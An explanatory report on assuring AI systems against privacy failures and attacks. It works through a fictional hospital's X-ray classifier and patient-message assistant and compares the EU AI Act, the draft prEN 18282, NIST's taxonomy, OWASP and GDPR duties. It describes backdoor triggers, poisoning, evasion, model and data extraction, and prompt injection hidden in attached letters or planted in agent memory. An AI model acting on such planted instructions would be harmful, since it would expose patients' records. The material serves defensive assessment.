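# Privacy, data protection and resistance to attack in AI assurance

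## What AI assurance is, and which attacks concern it

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence on whether an AI system meets stated requirements, and reporting the result to those who rely on it. These requirements can include accuracy, fairness, safety, privacy and resistance to deliberate attack. The last two overlap because several well-known attacks extract personal data from AI systems.

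The assessor is the person or body that judges the evidence, and may work inside the organisation, be paid a fee by it or be independent of it. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

Published definitions of assurance differ mainly in scope. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that covers evaluating a system's expected properties at every stage of its life. In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) use a definition from their employer, the American research organisation MITRE, that also includes managing risk. A drawback of the wider definition is that the same person can manage a risk and then judge how well they managed it, so the judgement is not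 independent.

### Audit, conformity assessment and certification

Kim and colleagues use terms from business accounting to distinguish assurance from audit in three ways. An audit examines what a system produces, while assurance also covers how people built and ran it. Audits mostly take place after deployment, but assurance continues throughout the system's lifecycle. The purpose of an audit is to find faults and rule breaches, whereas assurance is meant to help the people responsible fix them. On this view, an audit is one large part of assurance. Usage is not settled, however, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that uses "audit" to mean evaluation across the whole lifecycle.

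The third distinction seems the weakest, because an assessor who has spent months helping to improve a system has a stake in finding it improved. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose using assessors from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, though they concede that outsiders may not get the data they need.

Conformity assessment is a narrower, more formal procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements, usually those of a standard or a law such as the EU AI Act. Sometimes the provider may carry it out alone, and sometimes an outside body must. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes certification as the final confirmation that a system, method or organisation has met set criteria. A certificate is therefore only as informative as those criteria. If they don't cover tampered training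 data, a certified system may never have been tested for it.

### From requirement to judgement

The example from here on is an imaginary hospital that uses two AI components. One is a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and gives the probability of each of several diseases. A company trained it on scans that radiologists had labelled, including some scans from this hospital. The other is an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. The assistant reads patients' messages, drafts replies and can search the hospital's records. The hospital is the deployer of both components.

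Suppose the hospital's board asks whether the assistant protects patients' records. Nobody can test that requirement as it stands. Claims-based assurance, a version of which Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose for the US Department of Defense, turns such a requirement into statements that evidence could support or undermine. One suitable claim would be that no one who can only send messages to the assistant can make it disclose another patient's record. The evidence might include design documents, the results of attempted attacks, and logs from a trial period. The assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim well enough for a hospital to rely on it.

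The last step is harder than it looks. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 hostile messages and none of them works. If real attacks were random draws from the same pool of messages, this would put their success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But real attackers learn from their failures, and may need only one success. Proof that the search tool can only ever open the record of the patient who is writing could be stronger evidence than the 300 trials. It would establish most of the claim however clever the messages were, provided the running system matches the design and other patients' data cannot reach the assistant by another route.

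### Privacy, data protection and confidentiality

People often use these three words interchangeably, and a claim that muddles them is hard to test.

Privacy is people's interest in what others know about them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), connects privacy with autonomy, identity, dignity and the ability to consent to disclosure. Data protection is the set of legal duties that apply to personal data, such as having a lawful reason to use it and answering people who ask what an organisation holds on them. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis or the model itself, from anyone with no right to them.

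Ward and colleagues make much the same distinctions in their glossary. They define "Protect Data" in terms of the rights of data subjects (the people the data describe) and list confidentiality twice, once for personal privacy and once for proprietary information.

One of the three can fail while another holds. Suppose the hospital runs a language model over old messages to work out which patients are probably pregnant, and gives the list to its own marketing staff, whom it has authorised to see it. Confidentiality in the narrow sense holds, because no secret has reached anyone without permission, but privacy has failed, because the hospital now knows something that these patients never told it. Data protection has very likely failed too, though that depends on the law and on what the hospital told its patients. NIST warns of this sort of case when it says that AI can create new privacy risks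 by inferring what was previously private.

If a rival company steals the classifier's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers), confidentiality has failed, but nobody's privacy has suffered if those numbers reveal nothing about any patient. A hospital that ignores a patient's lawful request for a copy of their data breaches data protection even if nothing confidential has leaked. An assessor who reports only that "the data is secure" has therefore addressed confidentiality but not privacy or data protection.

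### Training, use and the attacker model

A classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. Call it $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. For training, the company has $n$ examples, each consisting of an X-ray $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the average error small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

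Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. The hospital puts in a new scan $x$ and reads off the answer $f_{\theta^*}(x)$. Language models work in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next piece of text as the label.

The formula shows three ways to attack the system. An attacker who can change the examples changes $\theta^*$ and with it every later answer, while one who can change only $x$ changes a single answer. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) calls these training-time and decision-time attacks. An attacker may also learn something about the parameters and the examples just by watching the answers, because the answers depend on the parameters, which depend on the examples.

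An attacker model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a test or proof holds only against the attacker described. For the hospital, one attacker might be a rival firm that wants the classifier, doesn't know how it works internally and can buy access to it. Another might be a contractor who labels scans, bears a grudge and can alter a few hundred labels. A defence that stops the rival firm may not stop the contractor. NIST (2026) uses similar categories in the latest draft of its attack taxonomy, which sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

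Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges between two extremes. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. A white-box attacker also knows the model's design and parameters. If the company built its classifier on a model that anyone can download, attackers start with white-box knowledge of much of it, whatever the company keeps secret afterwards.

Akula and Garibay divide the same scale into seven levels for assessors. At the first level, the assessor sees only the development process and has to work from checklists. At the second, they can query the model with made-up inputs. At the third, they have the real training inputs and can test whether the model reveals whose data it was trained on. At the fourth, they also have the true outcomes and can try inversion attacks, which reconstruct features of the training data from the model. The fifth and sixth levels let them retrain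 the model, first without and then with knowledge of what it was trained to optimise, and the seventh lets them see everything.

Akula and Garibay think checklists may be enough where the stakes are low, and that full access suits internal assessors best because it requires sharing so much. The most independent assessors therefore tend to have the least access. To test a claim about an attacker, an assessor needs at least the knowledge and abilities that attacker could have, and checklist access provides less than even the weakest attacker has.

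### The threats, in one hospital

*Evasion* means altering an input to a trained model to make the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. For example, a faint pattern added to an X-ray can make a classifier label a diseased lung as healthy, even though the image looks the same to a radiologist. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $r$, that makes $f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta)$ wrong.

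Li and colleagues describe two ways to measure resistance to this. An attack experiment searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The result is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller change. Mathematical verification gives a lower bound, a size below which no change can fool the model.

The attacker must also be able to make the change. Li and colleagues contrast altering image data in a computer's memory, which is difficult, with wearing patterned glasses to get past a face verification system, which is easy. In the hospital's case, this depends on whether the attacker can reach the image archive or can only stand in front of the scanner.

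*Poisoning* is tampering with training data or a pre-trained model so that the resulting model misbehaves. The contractor with a grudge could do this, or the company could download a doctored model as its starting point. Crude poisoning makes the classifier less accurate overall, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching that. A *backdoor* is harder to detect because it is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the classifier might read every scan correctly unless a small mark sits in one corner, in which case it reports no disease. An assessor could measure its accuracy on ten thousand ordinary scans and find nothing wrong, because none of them carries the mark.

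The next two threats concern the people in the training data. *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in that data. The attacker already has the record, perhaps a copy of somebody's X-ray, and checks how the classifier responds to it. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, so high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. If the company collected its scans from a tuberculosis clinic, learning that somebody's scan was in the training set amounts to learning a diagnosis. Differential privacy addresses this kind of leak by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals.

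*Training-data extraction* goes further and recovers training records, or parts of them, from the model. If the provider had trained the assistant on the hospital's old correspondence, the right prompt might make it reproduce a patient's message word for word. This is easy to confuse with a lookup failure, in which the assistant retrieves a record from the hospital's database and shows it to the wrong person. Both failures can reveal the same text, but they need largely different remedies. Tighter database permissions would prevent the lookup failure but not extraction, because an extracted message comes from the model's parameters.

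*Model extraction* is copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The rival firm sends the classifier a large number of scans, keeps the answers, and trains a copy on them. The direct loss is commercial and falls under confidentiality. But Li and colleagues note that stolen knowledge of a model is useful for making adversarial examples, so a black-box attacker who extracts a model gets closer to white-box knowledge. An assessor who treats model theft as only the provider's concern may therefore underestimate the risk of evasion.

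*Prompt injection* concerns the assistant alone. It means giving a language model instructions that override its intended use. In the direct form, a patient writes the instructions into a message. In the indirect form, the instructions are hidden in material that the model reads, such as a referral letter that a patient attaches, and the patient may not know they are there. Both forms work because the hospital's instructions, the patient's message and the attached letter all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell text it should obey from text it should only read. The harm depends largely on what the assistant can do. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies might produce a rude letter, while one that can search records might include another patient's history in the letter.

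Writers disagree about which of these threats belong to privacy and which to security. The threat cards that *Auditing AI systems in practice* recommends to auditors list re-identification and inference attacks under privacy, but model inversion under security, with poisoning and adversarial examples. Yet inversion, like inference, can expose personal data. If a privacy team and a security team each work through their own half of such a list, somebody has to check for threats that neither team has covered.

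### How the two concerns entered assurance

The division into separate headings goes back at least to 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its ethics guidelines: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

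On 17 July 2020 the group presented a checklist based on them, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). According to the European Commission, more than 350 stakeholders had taken part in a pilot of an earlier version. ALTAI covers resilience to attack and security under the second requirement, and privacy and data governance under the third. It is a self-assessment tool, so a developer or deployer could complete these parts without any outsider looking at the answers.

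The American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, followed in 2023. This general risk framework includes "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under the first, NIST names adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models and training data through the interfaces people use to access a system.

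NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. When data is sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy. For the hospital, this could mean a classifier that protects patients' scans well but misses more cases of a rare disease. NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, and leaves the choice to people who must justify it in context. The framework is being revised. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns privacy or resistance to attack.

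Ward and colleagues' map, published by MITRE in May 2025, draws on about 50 earlier frameworks and reports to identify 11 categories and 66 specific needs. "Secure" and "Private" are separate categories, though both include confidentiality. "Secure" also covers availability, integrity, resilience and the reduction of threats and vulnerabilities, while "Private" also covers consent, data protection and transparency about how data is used. Ward and colleagues found that the earlier frameworks did not share a set of categories and that their vocabulary was inconsistent beyond well-established terms such as safety and security. Even well-established terms are grouped differently. Fjeld and colleagues' 2020 review of 36 such documents groups security with safety, whereas NIST groups it with resilience and treats safety separately.

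Ward and colleagues' map is careful, but it plainly covers membership inference only in its broadest entries, such as the one on threats and vulnerabilities. Ward and colleagues define "Secure" as "resistant to unauthorized activities", but a person who carries out membership inference may do nothing unauthorised, since they only put scans through the classifier in the normal way. Under "Private", confidentiality is defined as the ability to restrict access to data, and this attacker never accesses the data. The broad entries are too general for an assessor to know what to test, so the assessor needs a list of named attacks.

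## Which threats standards and audit guides tell an assessor to check

Lawmakers, standards committees and security groups have published lists of named attacks on AI. They expect people to check for these attacks, but an attack's inclusion on a list is not evidence that the recommended defences work, because a committee can require a defence that no experiment has supported.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

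Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning (tampering with the training dataset), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

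The Act defines neither "confidentiality attacks" nor "model flaws", but Recital 76, in its preamble, mentions membership inference as an attack on trained models. The recital is useful because the article's general duty concerns attempts to alter a system, and working out whose X-ray was in the training data does not alter it. The contractor with a grudge is also hard to classify. The company authorised him to label scans, so it could argue that he is not an unauthorised third party. An assessor would do better to include him, since data poisoning is on the list.

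Prompt injection is not on the list. It could still fall under the general duty, since it changes a system's outputs, but only if the system is high-risk. The hospital's assistant may not be high-risk. The listed high-risk uses include triage of emergency patients, so an assistant that decides whose message is urgent might qualify, while one that only drafts replies probably would not.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would normally include a diagnostic classifier. Systems already on the market when the duties start are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design,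 so the hospital could be using an exempt classifier for years.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15(5) contains no method for meeting its requirements. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply one, and they have so far produced a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), known as prEN 18282. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

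The published text is a draft that CEN and CENELEC sent to their members for comment in May 2026. Its cover carries a warning that the text may change and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. Clause numbers differ between editions, so an assessor who cites a clause should name the edition. For example, the measures for detecting evasion are in clause 10.3.3 of the Slovenian edition but in 10.3.2 of the German one, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

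The free sample stops partway through the definitions. The clauses that contain the requirements are only in the paid version, so anyone who has not bought it has to judge them from the contents list, the scope and the introduction.

The draft's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. CEN-CENELEC classify membership inference, model inversion, model extraction and the extraction of a system's built-in instructions as confidentiality attacks. They also widen the definition of data poisoning to include data that a system looks up while in use. Planting a false allergy in the records that the hospital's assistant searches would therefore be data poisoning. If the planted text is an instruction to the assistant, it is indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines separately.

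The draft defines an adversarial example as involving a small change to a typical input, which could mislead a tester. Model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. Patterned glasses that fool a face verification system are evasion but not a small change, so a tester who tries only faint patterns would miss them.

#### Five threats and five steps

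Clause 10 pairs each of Article 15(5)'s five threats with five steps: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. This produces 25 subclauses, which an assessor could use as a grid. For data poisoning by the contractor, the company's entries might look like this:

- **Prevent:** limit how many labels one person can change without a second signature.
- **Detect:** have another radiologist relabel a random sample, and compare.
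- **Respond:** withdraw the classifier while someone investigates.
- **Resolve:** remove the bad labels and retrain.
- **Control:** keep a radiologist reading every scan, so that a wrong answer does less harm.

The grid is useful because a provider can easily fill in the first box and neglect the rest. Some boxes are much harder to fill than others. Membership inference, for example, is hard to detect because the attacker's queries may look exactly like ordinary use. Resolving it may mean retraining the model, which doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis has already been exposed.

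Clause 10.6 covers threats specific to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It is at most about a page long, since it starts on page 35 of the Slovenian edition and the next clause starts on page 36. It has no separate headings for the five steps, while data poisoning, a single threat, has all five over about two pages. The draft therefore probably offers much less detailed guidance for the assistant than for the classifier.

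The draft standard prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a lookup failure, in which the assistant opens the wrong patient's record, would fall under other standards. An assessor who checked only what the draft covers could pass an assistant that shows patients each other's records. The draft also does not replace requirements on data governance or human oversight.

#### Testing, and the promise of objective criteria

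Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its headings include tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, testing for the exploitation of models or algorithms, and red-team testing, in which people imitate attackers. Other headings cover acceptance criteria and the events in a system's life that trigger testing. Prompt injection has no test heading of its own, but a tester could include it under several of the existing ones.

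Adversarial testing includes a subclause on what the attacker is assumed to know, which any attacker model needs to include. A complete statement would also cover whether the attacker knows which defence is in place, since an adaptive attack exploits that knowledge.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. What might such a criterion look like? Suppose the company tests its classifier on $m$ scans, and lets an attacker change each scan by an amount no larger than $r$. The share that the classifier still reads correctly is

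$$A(r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(x_j+\delta)=y_j\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the minimum means the attacker picks the most harmful change available. $A(0)$ is ordinary accuracy, and $A(r)$ never rises as $r$ grows. A pass level might be $A(r)\ge 0.9$.

This rule is less objective than it looks. An attack experiment gives only an upper bound on $A(r)$, so the true figure may be below the pass level. More importantly, the result depends largely on the choice of $r$. If the classifier's ordinary accuracy is well above 90%, it will pass at a small enough $r$, however badly it does against changes that a real attacker could make.

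The draft is unlikely to set numerical pass levels. In the Slovenian edition, the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with two other testing clauses and the start of clause 12, which leaves very little room for levels that would suit both an X-ray classifier and a program that ranks job applicants. The Act also leaves the choice mostly to the provider in practice, because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose.

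Two of the draft's four principles loosen the criteria further. One lets the provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The other says that the draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is accurate. The first is harder to reconcile with objective criteria, because two competent assessors could disagree about what is reasonably attainable and whether the justification is good enough.

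The committee had some reason to write it this way, because defences against some attacks are immature and a strict pass level could have been impossible to meet or too low to be useful. The criteria are probably objective about procedure, meaning whether the provider identified the relevant attacks, stated what the attacker knows, set a threshold beforehand and ran the test. An assessor can check all of that and still not know whether the threshold was any good. The Act also lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems, so in those cases the person judging the justification may work for the company that wrote it.

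Choices like these are partly political, so it matters who can see and influence them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and the public interest in reading them prevailed. The case concerned finished standards, not drafts. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness in how AI standards are written. A patients' group could read the acceptance criteria if the final text were free, but it could object to them in time only if the drafting were open.

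### NIST's taxonomy, and what it adds on agents

The American taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as assistants. It groups attacks on both by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, and adds a fourth category, misuse, for generative AI.

An attack on *availability* makes a system useless or unreachable, for example by poisoning its training data so heavily that its answers become worthless. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce a wrong answer the attacker wants, as evasion and backdoors do. A *privacy* attack reveals information about the training data or the model. *Misuse* means getting a generative model to help with something its provider tried to block, such as writing malicious software.

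One technique can appear under several headings. The contractor could mislabel thousands of scans to ruin the classifier, which would harm availability, or plant a backdoor, which would harm integrity and could survive an ordinary accuracy test. The entry "tested for poisoning" is therefore too vague for an assurance report, and an assessor can use the taxonomy's terms to be more specific. Prompt injection can serve any of the four aims, depending on what the attacker wants the assistant to do.

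Readers who distinguish privacy from confidentiality may find it odd that Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under privacy. In prEN 18282 it is a confidentiality attack, which seems the better description.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index of attacks. According to NIST's slides on that edition, people can use the index to refer precisely to individual attacks, and companies can build compliance-checking products on it. The slides also mention new material on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and on supply-chain attacks, which reach a system through components made by others. Any such list goes out of date quickly, as the slides illustrate with a July 2024 search of one preprint server that found more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning since 2021.

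On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, with a separate index for those attacks. They matter for the hospital once its assistant can do more than write. If the assistant can cancel appointments, a hidden instruction in a referral letter can make it cancel one. If it keeps notes between conversations, an instruction planted by one patient may still be there when it answers the next. Testing single replies would not reveal the planted instruction, because the reply to the first patient could look normal.

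The taxonomy does not require testing or set a pass level. NIST intends it as a common language for other standards and for future guides to assessing security, some of which are under way. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) list "control overlays" (sets of security controls adapted to a type of system) for agents, language models, prediction and classification. They also list competitions that test programs for detecting backdoors. Results from such competitions can show whether a defence works.

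#### Why NIST now writes "SI"

The draft successor to AI 100-2 replaces "AI" with "super intelligence (SI)" for political reasons. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order covers federal agencies' communications and other non-statutory documents, and that for now "super intelligence" refers to the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI.

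In NIST's draft, an "SI system" can be a modest X-ray classifier, although superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability. An assessor should therefore not read the new word as limiting the taxonomy to very advanced systems.

Both terms will remain in use for some time. As Dickey notes, agencies need not rewrite older documents, and statutes and contracts still refer to AI. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) already has the new name, though its date is nine years before the order. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still use "AI". The two terms may also stop meaning the same thing, since the order also called for proposed legislation on a federal definition of the new term.

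### Baselines, attack lists and audit guides

EN 304 223 is a baseline security standard for AI from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology. It is not limited to high-risk systems, and its principles cover a system from design to the end of its life. Developers must test models and systems for security before releasing them to the organisations that will run them. The standard's guidance on threat modelling, the planning stage at which a developer works out who might attack and how, names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The standard does not set a success rate above which an attack counts as a system failure. It may be more relevant to the hospital's assistant than prEN 18282 because the assistant may not be high-risk.

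ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI, and its companion, ISO/IEC 27091, covers privacy. CEN-CENELEC took their definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes, so the European and international vocabularies should be fairly close. ISO/IEC 27090 contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a provider cannot properly claim certification against it.

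Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, is much closer to the work of testing. Its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. The list also includes disclosure of sensitive information, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency (giving a model more powers than its task needs). A separate list for machine learning covers evasion, membership inference and model theft. OWASP's AI testing guide describes tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data.

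These lists are easy to use and keep up with practice better than a law can. But a top-ten list ranks risks across many organisations, and a particular hospital's ranking may be quite different. For a classifier trained on scans from a tuberculosis clinic, membership inference could deserve first place.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes auditing guidelines to accompany a catalogue of security controls for AI. The guidelines help an auditor judge whether each control exists and operates, largely from policies, configurations and records. Such an audit can establish that the company restricts who may query the classifier, but an assessor would have to run an attack experiment to find out what a permitted user could learn from those queries.

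The table compares four of these documents threat by threat. "Test required" for prEN 18282 is based on the headings of its testing clause. OWASP's tests are voluntary.

| Threat | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 (draft) | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP lists and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
| Model poisoning | Named | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
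| Evasion | Named | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
| Membership inference | Only as a "confidentiality attack" | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
| Training-data extraction | Only as a "confidentiality attack" | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
| Model extraction | Only as a "confidentiality attack" | Named, test required | Named | Named, test described |
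| Prompt injection | Not named | Named, no test heading of its own | Named | Named, test described |
| **Pass level set?** | No | Has a clause on acceptance criteria, text on sale only | No | No numerical level |

The bottom row causes the most trouble in practice. If a provider reports that its system "passed" a membership inference test, the hospital has to find out what would have counted as failing and whether anyone decided that before seeing the result.

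### Why a certified management system is not a tested model

A provider may answer such questions with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines. The certifier examines whether the organisation assesses its risks, assigns people to deal with them, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. EN 18286 similarly covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, including their testing procedures.

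Suppose the company that built the classifier has such a certificate. It may have identified backdoors as a risk, judged them unlikely, recorded the decision and had a manager sign it. A certifier could accept this even though nobody had searched the model for a backdoor, and the certificate would still be valid if the model contained one. If the company did test the model, the certifier would normally check that the procedure existed and that staff followed it, without repeating the attack.

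CEN-CENELEC seem to take a similar view of the relationship. prEN 18282 covers the AI management system in an informative annex of recommended organisational controls, and testing in a separate clause of the main text.

The certificate still has some value. A test result describes one version of a model on one day, and the company may retrain the classifier next month. A working management system makes it more likely that someone will then repeat the test and act on a bad result. The hospital therefore has reason to ask for both the certificate and the latest test report, and to check that the report names the version the hospital is running.

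## What data-protection law asks an assessor to establish

A system can resist every attack on the list and still be unlawful if the organisation running it had no right to use the data. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any use of personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Unlike the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the GDPR already applies, and it covers both the hospital's assistant and its classifier.

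The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. These roles don't correspond exactly to deployer and provider. When the assistant answers patients, the hospital is the controller and the company hosting the assistant is probably the hospital's processor. But if the company also trains its next model on the patients' messages for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that training. An assessor should establish these roles first, because otherwise each organisation may produce documents showing that a duty belongs to the other.

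### Duties an assessor can check

Controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a missing record can itself be a breach.

Each purpose for which personal data is used needs a *lawful basis*, one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Health data also needs an exception under Article 9, such as the provision of health care. A ground that covers answering a patient's question does not automatically cover training a model on it, so the assessor has to check each purpose separately.

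*Data minimisation* means using only the data that a purpose requires. An assistant that confirms appointment times does not need psychiatric notes. An assessor can compare the fields its search tool can open with the fields its replies use. Giving the tool access to fewer fields also limits the damage from prompt injection.

Article 32 requires *security* appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. It doesn't mention attacks on AI, but a hospital that knows about prompt injection and has never tested for it would struggle to show that its security is appropriate.

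The right of *access* lets patients obtain a copy of their data, which here would include the assistant's drafts and logs as well as the medical record. The right of *erasure* applies on certain grounds, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. It has exceptions, such as for medical records, which the law usually obliges a hospital to keep for years. That exception would not normally cover a second copy in a training set. An assessor can file a trial request to check whether staff find the logs.

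### An impact assessment for the assistant

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. It lists large-scale use of health data as one such case, so the hospital almost certainly needs a DPIA. A DPIA must have at least four parts.

| Required part | What the hospital might write | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
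| The processing and its purposes | The assistant reads a message, searches the writer's record and drafts a reply, which a nurse sends. The company deletes messages after 30 days. | Whether the contract, settings and logs match this |
| Necessity and proportionality | Drafting needs appointments, medicines and recent letters, but no other notes. | Which fields the tool can open, and which it uses |
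| Risks to patients | Another patient's record appears in a reply. A letter contains a hidden instruction. The company trains on messages. | Whether the risks are the patients' and not only the hospital's |
| Measures against those risks | The tool opens only the writer's record. A nurse approves each reply. The contract forbids training. | Attack tests on the tool, and how often nurses reject a draft |

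The hospital must also seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and consult the regulator if a high risk would remain despite the measures. A DPIA is the controller's own prediction, so it is poor evidence that any measure works and more useful as a list of claims to test. For example, if nurses approve 99.8% of drafts within three seconds, their review is probably a weak safeguard.

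### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The duties described so far concern data going into or coming out of a system. It is much less clear whether they also apply to the model's parameters. If the classifier contains personal data, the hospital is processing the data of other hospitals' patients just by storing the classifier, and those patients may have rights over it. If it doesn't, the GDPR governs the training and each later use, but not the storage of the classifier.

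At the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data may be anonymous, but regulators must decide case by case.

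Two likelihoods have to be insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model. The other is that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. Both take account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and whatever else that person may know. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two likelihoods for person $i$, the test is roughly

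$$\max_i\, \max(p_i,\, q_i) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest likelihood that still counts as insignificant. The EDPB gives no number for it. The maximum matters because providers tend to report averages. Among 100,000 patients, an average extraction rate of 0.01% could mean that ten patients' data comes out every time and nobody else's ever does. That model would fail.

The EDPB expects regulators to look at how thoroughly the controller tested the model. Its examples of attacks are:

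- membership inference, and attribute inference, which works out an unknown fact about a person
- exfiltration, meaning getting data out of the model
- regurgitation, in which the model's output repeats training data
- model inversion
- reconstruction of training records.

Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. The level of testing may also vary with who can access the model, since a model that anyone can download faces more kinds of attacker than one that only a few employees can use.

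The EDPB would ideally see documents including any DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary, and the data protection officer's advice. The documents should also include the attacker model behind the design, the measures taken at each stage of the AI model's life, and the ratio of training data to parameters. Test reports should state who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. The provider should also record what it told deployers about the remaining risks. If a regulator cannot confirm from these documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

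Whether the model contains personal data also matters for the hospital. If it does, and the company trained the classifier unlawfully, regulators should ask whether the hospital made appropriate checks before using it, for instance on where the data came from. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A company that may have trained its model unlawfully therefore has a strong reason to claim the model is anonymous, so the assessor has reason to examine that claim closely.

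### The Hamburg authority's case, and the reply

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which Hamburg's regional data protection commissioner published five months before the EDPB's opinion, takes the opposite position. It concludes that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one does not count as processing personal data.

The argument starts from how these models handle text. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are mostly fragments of words. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model has no entry for the whole name. This proves little because, as the EDPB points out, information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A computer also stores a photograph of a face, for example, as numbers that look nothing like a face.

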